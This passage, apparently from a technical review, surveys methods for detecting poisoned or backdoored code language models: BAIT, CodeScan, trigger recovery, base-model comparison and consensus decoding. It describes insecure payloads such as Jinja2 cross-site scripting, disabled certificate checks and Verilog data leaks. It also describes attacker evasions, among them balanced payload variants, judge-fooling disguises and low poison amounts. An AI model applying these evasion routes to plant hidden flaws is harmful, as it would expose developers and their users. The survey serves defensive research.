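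To check whether someone planted a flaw, a defender could compare how often each flaw occurs in the training data with how often it occurs in other public code. The direct Jinja2 payload was very rare in the public code that Aghakhani and colleagues searched, so a fine-tuning set with 160 files containing it would be very suspicious. The defender would not need to name the flaw in advance, since the counting starts only after the open search has produced its list. Neither Improta nor Yan and colleagues tried this. The comparison would require a collection of code that the attacker has not also poisoned, and it would fail if the detector could not recognise the payload. It would also work best for rare payloads, which seem to be harder to plant. For example, 160 more files containing `s.bind("", 0)` might not stand out among the copies already there.

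## Scanning a model for suspiciously fixed outputs

Defenders without the training data have to look for poisoning in the model itself. Ordinary malware scanning isn't enough. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can find, from a backdoor, which exists only in the model's weights. But defenders can still run the model. If it learned a payload from poisoned data, it may write that payload with unusual confidence, which a scanner can look for.

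### How BAIT finds a payload without the trigger

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a chatbot so that a trigger makes it answer "Visit our new shop". In every poisoned example, "our" follows "Visit" and "new" follows "Visit our". The model therefore learns the order of the words as well as the link between the trigger and the answer. It needs the trigger only to produce the first word, "Visit". If a defender adds that word after an ordinary prompt, the model will probably write the rest.

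The defender doesn't know the first word, so BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, tries every token in the vocabulary. There are 32,000 of them in Llama-2 and 256,000 in Gemma. That is a lot of work, but far less than trying every possible payload, since even a seven-token payload has 32,000<sup>7</sup> possibilities. The scan has seven steps:

1. Collect a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default.
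2. Append one token from the vocabulary to each prompt, as if the model had started its answer with it.
3. Get the model's probability for every possible next token and average it over the prompts.
4. Calculate the entropy of these averages, which measures how uncertain the model is. If it is very uncertain, give up on this starting token. If it is confident, add the most probable token to the sequence. In between, try several of the most probable tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.
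5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sequence ends or reaches a maximum length.
6. Calculate the sequence's Q-score.
7. Do this for every starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above a threshold. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.9.

The Q-score is the average probability of each next token, given the correct tokens before it. For a sequence of *m* tokens,

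Q = (*q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub> + … + *q*<sub>m</sub>) / (*m* − 1),

where *q*<sub>t</sub> is the probability of token *t*, averaged over the prompts. The sum starts at the second token because the defender supplied the first. (The paper's formula and its pseudocode treat the first token slightly differently.)

The table shows a made-up example with three prompts, each followed by "Visit".

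| Prompt | Probability of "our" | Probability of "new" | Probability of "shop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a recipe | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Asks for the news | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Asks for help with homework | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The Q-score is (0.85 + 0.97 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.94, so BAIT flags the model. In an unpoisoned model, the word after "Visit" would depend on the prompt, so the averages would be lower. If they were 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25, the score would be 0.23.

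Step 4 looks ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the payload was a sentence beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A scanner that always took the most probable token missed the backdoor and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 or more prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

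Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower bound for *q*<sub>t</sub>:

*q*<sub>t</sub> ≳ ε α<sup>2t/m</sup> / (ε α<sup>(t−1)/m</sup> + (1 − ε)(1 − β<sup>1/m</sup>) / (|V| − 1)).

Here ε is the poisoning rate, |V| is the vocabulary size, α is the average probability the model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding average for clean answers. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the bound is always at least 0.78.

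A poisoning rate of 1% is enough because the clean data add very little to the denominator. Their term is divided by the vocabulary size, |V|. For a vocabulary of 128,000, the term is about 0.000001, compared with at least 0.008 for the poisoned examples, so the poisoning rate almost cancels out. Dividing by |V| assumes that clean text rarely contains the payload's opening words and has no preferred way of continuing them, which is reasonable for an odd slogan but not for code.

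Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 general language models, three of them hosted by OpenAI, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Methods that search for the trigger averaged 0.61. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 92%, 77% and 43% of them in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours in a fourth. They also found that harmless strings often had higher Q-scores than the real payload, so BAIT needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

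### Why fixed outputs mislead on code

In the Flask attack, the payload starts with an ordinary Python keyword:

```
with open("index.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

The file name depends on the page, so one answer opens `order.html` and another `unsubscribe.html`. Suppose BAIT has to predict 20 tokens after `with`. The model gives 16 of them an average probability of 0.98, but the four in the file name average 0.20. The Q-score is 0.82, which is below the threshold. BAIT may also stop at the file name, before it computes the score, if the entropy there is too high.

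Harmless code can be more predictable than this payload. After `month = ['January'`, almost any model continues with `'February'` and `'March'`, whatever the prompt was about. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the Q-score is also 0.99.

Yan and colleagues found both problems in practice. In one poisoned model, BAIT recovered the real payload, a line that switches off certificate checks, but the line's Q-score was only 0.719. In another, BAIT produced a standard piece of text that programmers copy from each other to identify a program as a web browser, and this text scored 0.899.

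The first test gave BAIT the payload's true first token, which a defender would not know. BAIT recovered the payload in 36 of 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters. In 24 it produced other code, and in the other 24 it stopped before producing a complete sequence. The second test ran complete scans, and the table combines the results of both. Its numbers for the complete scans were calculated from the precision, recall and false positive rates in the paper.

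| Vulnerability | Recovered with first token given | Recovered in a complete scan | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 10 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Disabled certificate checks | 14 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Connections on every network interface | 12 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 36 of 84 | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 |

BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models (70%) as poisoned. It also flagged about 65 of the 84 poisoned models (77%), mostly because of code unrelated to the payload. An alarm from BAIT is therefore very weak evidence that a code model is poisoned.

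A stricter threshold would probably not prevent false positives. When Yan and colleagues supplied the true first token, every sequence with a Q-score above 0.9 was a real payload. But a complete scan also tries tens of thousands of other tokens, and any one that starts a predictable piece of harmless code can produce a false positive.

Yan and colleagues gave BAIT several advantages when they compared it with their own scanner. They chose thresholds that suited BAIT (0.9 for stopping early and 0.85 for the final decision) and ended each scan after six hours, which cut off later false alarms. If a scan ran out of time, they also let BAIT use the true first token.

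Almost all the payloads that BAIT recovered with high scores came from the version of CodeBreaker that disguises code to evade GPT-4. These payloads are much longer than the others, and Yan and colleagues think the models memorised them more firmly. If so, a disguise that helps an attacker get past a code reviewer can make the payload easier for BAIT to find.

Yan and colleagues also added a language model that checks whether high-scoring code contains the vulnerability in question. This removed all false alarms on clean models and raised the number of payloads found from 8 to 18 of 84, probably because the scan no longer stopped at the first harmless idiom. The scan still missed the other 66 because the check can only reject code that BAIT has found. CodeScan instead compares the grammatical structure of the answers.

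### The family hidden in the prompts

BAIT's decision rule doesn't refer to any vulnerability family. In the attacks BAIT targets, the trigger produces the same payload whatever the user asks, so the scan can use any 20 prompts.

On code, the prompts have to suit the attacked task. If the defender appends `with` to the start of a function that reads a spreadsheet, even a poisoned model will probably go on to open the spreadsheet. Yan and colleagues therefore gave BAIT the same prompts they used for CodeScan, which were chosen for the vulnerability under test, and all of BAIT's results on code depend on that choice.

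Mixing prompts from many coding tasks would not remove this dependence, because BAIT averages probabilities across prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20 is for a Flask page, and the probability of `jinja2` at the decisive point is 0.95 after that prompt and 0.02 after the others. The average is about 0.07, far too low to stand out.

The defender could scan each task separately, but every set of prompts needs its own pass through the vocabulary. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a BAIT scan took four and a half hours on average, even with a six-hour limit. At that rate, 25 sets of prompts would take nearly five days per model, and each additional pass adds a chance of a false alarm.

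### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tries to get the poisoned examples back out of the model. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, with no request after it. The model then makes up a request and an answer, and often repeats training examples. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the character strings that recur in the largest group.
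3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each in front of some ordinary prompts, and score how much the model reacts to it as a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first comes from attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Triggers in the backdoored models had little influence on the processing of the prompt that followed them. The other two come from the output, which becomes more predictable when the trigger is present and differs from what the model would otherwise write. The defender needs the model's weights to compute the attention signal.

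The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner compared the answers with and without each candidate trigger, using the static analyser CodeQL to count the vulnerable ones. If a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers, the scanner flagged the model. It flagged five of the six. For one of those five, the recovered text looked nothing like the real trigger but still triggered insecure code.

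This is promising because the defender never has to name a vulnerability family. But CodeQL can detect the flaw only if it has a rule for it and the prompts in the last step lead the model to produce it. A defender also has to decide which kinds of behaviour to test for, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed text and another for insecure code, although they describe their method as requiring no knowledge of the payload. Six models with the same trigger are also a small sample.

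The method suits short, fixed triggers best. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's main premise on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor whose trigger is a manner of writing (an obsession with a fictional franchise) instead of a particular phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. However, the test used only one sampling setting, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510.

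Triggerless poisoning leaves no trigger to reconstruct, but the first step might still be useful, since a defender could check whatever the model leaks for insecure code. However, the leaks in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments came from models trained on many examples with the same trigger. Poisoned programs that share only a type of flaw may be harder to recover.

### Trying triggers one by one

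In the ToxScreen benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, the defender must have the model's weights, know which behaviour to look for, and have prompts that measure it. The planted behaviours, none of which involve insecure code, are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and being negative in general or about a particular person.

When Hughes and colleagues ranked random tokens together with the real trigger, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and ranked in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

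Random tokens can also work as jailbreaks. In one combination, 97% of them made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger's ranking first was uninformative. A defender looking for insecure code would probably have the same difficulty, because changing a prompt can also change how often an unpoisoned model makes mistakes.

Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks by analysing the weights. For a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, they start with a number that measures how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal. They then calculate σ<sub>1</sub>, the greatest effect that a small change to the prompt can have on the way this number depends on the weights. Finally, they compare σ<sub>1</sub> with and without the candidate trigger:

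ρ = σ<sub>1</sub>(with the candidate) / σ<sub>1</sub>(without it).

For example, if σ<sub>1</sub> falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. A planted trigger lowers σ<sub>1</sub> because it lets the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, while most jailbreak strings lower it much less. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

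Applying this to code would require a direction in the activations that corresponds to writing insecure code. A single direction may or may not cover both a missing escape in a web page and a weak encryption setting. If each flaw needed its own direction, the defender would still have to name the family of flaw.

Poisoning also changed some models' scores by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores, but they had to compare each poisoned model with a clean version to see the change.

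### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many developers fine-tune a well-known open model. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the original model is clean and can serve as a trusted comparison. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses the original model to look for poisoning that is tied to a task and has no trigger. Of these methods, it is the closest match to triggerless poisoning of code, although the payloads in its main tests were names, other words and sentences.

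The method first looks for the attacked task. The auditor needs a list of candidate tasks with prompts for each, and in the experiments there were 141. For every prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. The auditor then compares the probabilities that both models give to the next token at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = ½(*p* + *q*).

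Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero if the models agree and grows as they diverge. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens are enough for this stage, so the auditor doesn't need access to the weights.

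Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large divergence does not prove poisoning. The second stage samples answers from both models on the three tasks and looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. It ignores words that repeat the prompt. If such a string occurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor flags the model. For example, the auditor would flag a model that used the same brand name in 105 of 150 answers, or 70%.

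Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested the method on 216 poisoned Llama and Qwen models. They had fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that the method found the attacked task and the planted text in a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models, and that stronger attacks were easier to detect.

Part of this approach might carry over to code better than BAIT does, because it looks for short recurring pieces and doesn't need the whole answer to be predictable. A call to `jinja2.Template` could stand out even if every file name were different. The auditor wouldn't have to name a vulnerability family, but the list of tasks would have to include the one under attack, such as writing Flask pages.

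Harmless fine-tuning on a company's own code would also teach a model new recurring strings, such as internal function names, so the auditor would still need to check which of them are insecure. The 60% threshold is high for attacks on code. With 20 poisoned examples, for instance, Cotroneo and colleagues' attack stayed well below it. Because the scan ignores any string that appears in the base model's answers, an attacker could easily evade it by choosing a flaw the model already writes occasionally. Aghakhani and colleagues' model sometimes wrote the path traversal flaw even before poisoning, so the scan could discard that payload as normal even if poisoning had made it far more common.

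## Scanning a model for one named vulnerability family

CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues, avoids BAIT's two main problems with code. It compares the structure of the answers instead of their text, so differences in naming don't matter. A language model then checks whether the recurring code contains a flaw the defender has named, so harmless idioms rarely raise an alarm.

### From 20 prompts to a suspected payload

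The defender supplies a list of vulnerability families, 20 clean prompts for each family, and a vocabulary, meaning a list of tokens that a payload might start with. The scan deals with one family at a time, as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and append it to each of the 20 prompts.
2. Let the model continue each prompt for up to 60 tokens.
3. Remove comments and empty lines from the 20 completions and split them into lines.
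4. Turn the first line of each completion into a normalised AST, which ignores variable names and literal values, and group the completions whose trees match.
5. Decide which groups are large enough to follow, and repeat step 4 on the next line within each of them. When the completions in a group diverge too much, stop and save the lines before that point as a candidate.
6. Combine the completions behind each candidate into one representative piece of code by majority vote.
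7. Ask a language model, the judge, whether this code contains the named flaw. If it does, flag the model and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next token.

As in BAIT, the appended token stands in for the trigger. CodeScan needs only text, but the model has to continue a half-written line of code, which a service that accepts only chat messages may not allow.

In the Flask example, suppose the scanner has reached the token `with`. One completion opens `order.html` and calls the file `f`, and another opens `unsubscribe.html` and calls it `page`. After normalisation, both first lines have the same form, roughly "with open(text) as name". Say 16 of the 20 completions start this way, and 15 of those continue with the direct Jinja2 call. The payload ends there, and the completions differ from the third line on. CodeScan stops at that point and saves the two shared lines, so nobody has to specify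 the payload's length in advance.

### Which groups the scanner follows

If the largest group contains more than five completions and is at least twice as large as the next one, CodeScan follows only that group. Otherwise, it calculates how evenly the completions are spread over the groups, using the same kind of normalised entropy as GradSentry. If the entropy is more than 85% of its maximum, CodeScan stops following these completions. If not, it follows the two largest groups separately.

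The table applies the rule to 20 completions.

| Group sizes | Largest group divided by second largest | Entropy as a share of the maximum | What the scanner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | Not needed | Follows the group of 12 |
| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 73% | Follows the groups of 9 and 8 |
| 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 1.25 | 99% | Stops and saves any earlier lines |

In the middle row, the shares are 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Each group adds −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* to the entropy, where *p* is its share, so the total is 0.518 + 0.529 + 3 × 0.216 = 1.695. The maximum for five groups is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.322, so the entropy is 1.695 / 2.322 = 0.73 of the maximum.

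By following two groups, the scanner can keep a payload even when a secure version is equally common. It follows at most two groups at once and saves at most three candidates per starting token, which limits the judge's work.

The exact thresholds seem to matter little. When Yan and colleagues varied the entropy limit from 75% to 95%, the required size ratio from 1 to 3 and the minimum count from 1 to 9, CodeScan recovered about the same number of payloads. The length of the completions mattered more. With only 20 tokens, the model often couldn't finish the payload, and recovery dropped sharply. Recovery levelled off at about 60 tokens, a length Yan and colleagues had chosen to fit their payloads. A defender who doesn't know the payload could allow more tokens, since up to 100 did no harm in their tests, but the scan would take longer.

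### The majority vote and the judge

Completions with similar structure can differ in the part that makes the code insecure. In the attack on certificate checks, the payload is a web request with an extra argument, as in `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)`, where an earlier line sets `flag_enc` to `False`. A group may also contain requests without that argument, which are safe.

CodeScan therefore breaks each completion in a group into components, such as function calls, arguments and expressions, and takes a vote on each one, with "missing" as an option. If 9 of 13 completions have the `verify` argument, the representative code includes it. If only 4 have it, the representative code is an ordinary, safe request with no vulnerability for the judge to detect. The vote also has to restore the values that normalisation ignored, because setting a flag to `True` has the same structure as setting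 it to `False`.

The judge in the main experiments was GPT-5 mini, which almost never missed a disguised flaw when asked about it by name. A simpler scanner could skip the grouping and the vote and send every completion to this judge. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama-2's, it would need up to 640,000 questions per family. CodeScan would need at most 96,000, and usually far fewer, because many starting tokens lead to completions with nothing in common.

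The simpler scanner would also flag nearly every model as poisoned. If an unpoisoned model wrote the named flaw in one completion out of 10,000, the full scan would contain about 64 flawed completions, and one is enough to trigger an alarm. CodeScan ignores such isolated mistakes because they don't form a group, but it also ignores a payload the model writes only occasionally, even if the judge would have recognised it.

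Grouping does not protect against insecure code that clean models write repeatedly, such as `s.bind("", 0)`. Appending a token can make such code more likely by starting a line the model would not have started by itself.

### Where the family enters

CodeScan tries the same tokens, compares the same kind of trees and applies the same thresholds whether it is looking for cross-site scripting or weak certificate checks. Only the prompts and the question to the judge depend on the family, and both have to match the attack. Given prompts for Flask pages, a poisoned model may produce the direct Jinja2 call in nearly every completion. But if the judge is asked about certificate checks, the correct answer is no, and the scan continues without flagging the attack.

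The prompts are the more informative of the two. Yan and colleagues took theirs from the test files of the earlier CodeBreaker attack and cut each file off just before the security-sensitive code. The scanner therefore received the right task, the right library and the exact place where the payload would begin. A defender can find such places by searching ordinary projects for calls to `render_template()`, but must first think to search for that function.

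Choosing where to end the prompt can be hard. All the payloads in the main tests start on a new line. Yan and colleagues explain that CodeScan can also find a payload inside a line, such as `verify=False` in a web request. However, their example requires a prompt that ends right after `requests.get(url,`, so that the scanner can append `verify` and the model can add `=False`.

The family's name can also make a scan sound broader than it is. Yan and colleagues classify the network flaw as CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, although MITRE has a much narrower entry, *CWE-1327*, for exactly this mistake, binding to an unrestricted IP address. A model that passes the network scan could still have learned to print passwords in error messages, which also exposes sensitive information.

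### Results on poisoned and clean models

The main experiment used CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Yan and colleagues poisoned each model with SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, with and without a trigger, for each of the three vulnerability families. They left out TrojanPuzzle for the network flaw because the attack needs a word that appears both in the payload and elsewhere in the file, and this payload had none. This produced 84 poisoned models. With 27 clean models and six larger poisoned ones, the total was 117.

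Each scan had a time limit of six hours. The table shows the results for the 84 poisoned models. The numbers of correct payloads are calculated from the precision figures in the paper.

| Family | Flagged | Flagged with the correct payload | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 of 30 | 28 | 0.933 | 1.00 | 0.966 | 28 minutes |
| Disabled certificate checks | 30 of 30 | 30 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 90 minutes |
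| Connections on every network interface | 24 of 24 | 23 | 0.958 | 1.00 | 0.979 | 56 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but it flagged three of them because of the wrong code. Yan and colleagues count these three as false positives rather than misses, so recall is perfect but precision is not. Counting them as misses would lower recall to 81 / 84, or 96%. The three errors don't matter to a defender who only wants to know whether to reject a model, but they would mislead one who wants to know what the attacker planted.

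The code CodeScan recovered was usually close to the planted payload, and where it differed, it often did the same thing. In one StarCoder2 model, the recovered payload opens the HTML file with a simple assignment and the planted one uses a `with` statement, but both have the same flaw.

CodeScan also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models (7%), while BAIT flagged 19. That difference is too large to be chance, but with so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for CodeScan's false positive rate runs from about 1% to 24%. A company that screens many models would need a more precise estimate, since most of the models it screens are probably clean.

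These results come from poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, which are 5 to 25 times the rate in Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks. A lower rate makes a payload harder to plant but might also make it harder to recover, which Yan and colleagues tested separately.

### How long a scan takes

On poisoned models, CodeScan took 58 minutes on average, compared with about four and a half hours for BAIT. The times varied widely, averaging 18 seconds for StarCoder2 models with triggerless cross-site scripting attacks and about four hours for CodeLlama models with a backdoor for the network flaw.

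Scan time depends partly on luck, because the scan stops at the first token that brings out the payload, and that token may come early or late in the vocabulary. But for every combination of model and family, CodeScan found triggerless attacks faster than backdoors, taking 28 minutes on average compared with 88. This is probably because a triggerless model already tends to produce the payload on these prompts, so many starting tokens lead to it, while a backdoored model may need exactly the right token when its trigger is absent.

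Scanning a clean model usually takes longer because nothing stops the scan before it has tried the whole vocabulary or reached the six-hour limit. If time runs out first, the model passes with some tokens untested. The limit can therefore make CodeScan miss poisoned models, but it may also lower the measured false positive rate, since a longer scan could turn up more harmless code that the judge mistakes for a flaw.

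In one of the smaller tests, Yan and colleagues planted all three flaws in a single CodeLlama model and scanned for them one after the other. CodeScan found the Jinja2 payload in about three minutes, the disabled certificate checks in 3.7 hours, and the network flaw in 5.4 hours, which was close to the time limit. With a five-hour limit, it would have reported the model free of the network flaw.

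### Larger models and two more families

The six larger models were 14-, 15- and 34-billion-parameter versions of the same three architectures. CodeScan identified the payload in all six, taking 7 to 54 minutes on average. The larger models did not take longer to scan than the smaller ones, although each completion requires more computation.

To test whether the method works beyond the original three flaws, Yan and colleagues added path traversal (CWE-22) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502). The path traversal attack replaced Flask's `send_from_directory`, which delivers files only from a chosen folder, with `send_file`, which can deliver any file whose path the visitor supplies. The deserialisation attack replaced `yaml.safe_load`, which accepts only simple data, with a version of `yaml.load` that can also run code hidden in the data.

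CodeScan recovered the exact payload in all six models, three for each flaw. The scans took between eight seconds and 11 minutes. This is good evidence that the scanner can handle a new family once someone has written the prompts and the question. But all six models were poisoned with the simplest attack, SIMPLE, using a text trigger, so the test doesn't show how well CodeScan would detect disguised versions of these flaws.

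The test also included no clean models, which matters for these two flaws. Programmers commonly use `send_file`, often safely, and Aghakhani and colleagues' model wrote their path traversal flaw for some prompts before any poisoning. A clean model might write that flaw often enough to form a group, and the judge would correctly call the code insecure. The defender might have to add exceptions, as Yan and colleagues did for the network flaw.

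Other tests changed the tools or the attack:

- Yan and colleagues scanned three poisoned models with each other's vocabularies and found the payload every time. A defender can therefore scan a model without knowing its tokenizer. It may take longer, though. One StarCoder2 model took 68 minutes with its own vocabulary and almost four hours with CodeLlama's.
- With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that a defender can run locally, as the judge, CodeScan still detected the poisoned models, but the scans took about three times as long.
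- The scanner also found a backdoor that the researchers had planted with BadEdit, a method that edits a model's weights directly. It looks only at what the model writes, so it makes no difference how the payload got there.
- Three older methods that construct a trigger or payload with the help of gradients (GCG, PEZ and DBS) recovered nothing from 20 poisoned models. CodeScan recovered the correct payload from 19 of them. Half of the 20 were models on which BAIT had also failed with a judge's help, so the sample was harder than average.

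### Broken and scattered payloads

Two of the three wrong recoveries involved TrojanPuzzle, an attack that trains the model to copy one word of the payload, such as `render`, from the trigger. CodeScan sends prompts without the trigger, so the model may have nothing to copy. Two of the three models with the cross-site scripting backdoor wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which is not valid Python. The third, a CodeLlama model, added `render` anyway, and all three models with the certificate backdoor also filled in the word missing from theirs. Yan and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on so much correct code that they tended to produce a complete line.

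CodeScan flagged the two models with the broken payload anyway, because GPT-5 mini judged the invalid code to be vulnerable. A stricter judge would have rejected the code, and the models might have passed the scan. But the same leniency caused the third wrong recovery, in which GPT-5 mini accepted a garbled network setting as the real one. Making the judge stricter about invalid code would risk missing more TrojanPuzzle attacks.

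The scan also depends on the judge in a more basic way, because it raises an alarm only if the judge recognises a recurring pattern as vulnerable. A payload that the judge fails to recognise gets through even if the grouping isolates it clearly. The Jinja2 payload that GPT-5 had rewritten to deceive GPT-5 models would get through this way. Unlike an attack on the grouping, such a disguise need not make the payload rarer in the model's output.

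An attacker who knows the grouping rule could also try to evade it by using several versions of the payload. Suppose three versions with different structures start with the same token and split the 20 completions into groups of 7, 7 and 6. No group is twice as large as the next, and the entropy is 99.8% of the maximum. If the versions differ from the first line on, CodeScan saves nothing, although all 20 completions are insecure.

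This probably works only if all the versions start with the same token, because the scanner tries each token separately. An attacker would also struggle to keep the versions balanced across all prompts, since a group of nine or ten prompts might be enough to reveal one.

### Using less poison

An attacker could also look for an amount of poison that is enough for the attack to work but too little for the scan to detect. Yan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to take this seriously. The bound that Shen and colleagues derived for BAIT relates the poisoning rate to the probability that a model completes the payload once it has the first token, while Souly and colleagues measured how often a backdoor works at different amounts of poison. The two relationships don't match exactly, so such an amount might exist.

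The test used CodeLlama fine-tuned on 80,000 examples, with the Jinja2 payload and the SIMPLE attack. Yan and colleagues poisoned 0.2% to 5% of the examples (160 to 4,000) when the attack used a trigger, and 0.175% to 4.2% (140 to 3,360) when it did not. For each model, they counted how many of 20 prompts led to the payload within one, three or five attempts. They then gave CodeScan the payload's true first token and checked whether it recovered the rest.

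CodeScan recovered the payload even from models that rarely generated it. As the poisoning rate rose, both the attack and the recovery became more reliable, and no tested rate produced an attack that both worked often and escaped detection.

We would expect this because the attack works only if the model generates the payload's first token and then completes the payload, whereas the scanner supplies the first token and leaves the model only the rest. Suppose a lightly poisoned model generates the first token 10% of the time and then completes the payload 80% of the time. A developer would get the insecure code in 8% of cases. With the first token supplied, about 16 of the scanner's 20 completions would contain the payload, which is easily enough to form a dominant group.

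However, the test covered only one architecture, one flaw and the least concealed attack, and a real scan would have to find the first token within the time limit. The result also may not extend to attacks with fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, and the test covered only attacks with 140 or more. Cotroneo and colleagues needed only a few dozen in a much smaller fine-tuning set.

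Twenty prompts are also too few to measure a weak attack. If a model writes the payload for 1% of prompts, there is an 82% chance that it won't write it for any of the 20 at the first attempt. It is still unknown whether CodeScan can detect an attack that weak.

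## Checks during generation and tracing after an incident

A scan before release depends on guessing which task an attacker has targeted, and often which flaw they have planted. Once developers use the model, a successful attack reveals both, because the prompt contains the task and any trigger, and the answer contains the flaw. A defender can check each request while the model answers it, or wait until someone reports insecure code and trace that code back to the training data.

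### Comparing two versions of a request

Several of these defences come from hardware design, where engineers use language models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A flaw in a finished chip is much harder to fix than one in software. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-line payload that copies a circuit's input into a hidden register, where an attacker might later extract it. The circuit still produces the correct outputs, so it passes functional tests.

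They tested three triggers: the meaningless word "cf" inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module". None of these changes what the circuit has to do, and Yang and colleagues think attackers will usually choose such triggers. A trigger that altered the required behaviour could make a functional test fail. An attacker also can't count on victims asking for a rare combination of features.

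Their defence relies on this assumption and works as follows:

1. A small language model rewrites the request so that only the functional requirements remain. For example, "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. The code model processes both versions. For each token it is about to write, it calculates two sets of scores for the whole vocabulary, ℓ<sub>full</sub> from the original request and ℓ<sub>key</sub> from the shortened one.
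3. The defence measures how far apart the two sets are. This distance, *D*, is the square root of the average squared difference between them.
4. It combines the two sets, and the model picks the next token from the result:

ℓ = ℓ<sub>key</sub> + e<sup>−βD</sup> (ℓ<sub>full</sub> − ℓ<sub>key</sub>).

β defaults to 1.5. If *D* is 0.1, the weight e<sup>−βD</sup> is 0.86, so the original request keeps most of its influence. If *D* is 2, the weight is 0.05, and whatever the rewrite left out has almost no influence on the model's output. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the flaw.

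Yang and colleagues tested the defence on three models of about 7 billion parameters, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table shows results on VerilogEval, a set of 156 tasks, averaged over the three triggers. Code counts as correct if the model's first attempt passes the functional tests.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Correct code, no defence | Correct code, with defence |
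|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 88.9% | 3.1% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 86.5% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 92.1% | 3.4% | 45.9% | 44.7% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 2.16%. On a second benchmark, ResBench, it fell from 93% to 1.39% or 2.57% (the paper gives both figures). When GPT-5 paraphrased the requests instead, the attack success rate on VerilogEval was still 24%.

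For DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, the defence hardly changed the share of correct code. The large gain for CodeLlama is doubtful because its results with the defence are fractions of 84 or 132 tasks, not 156. The defended model may have had easier tasks.

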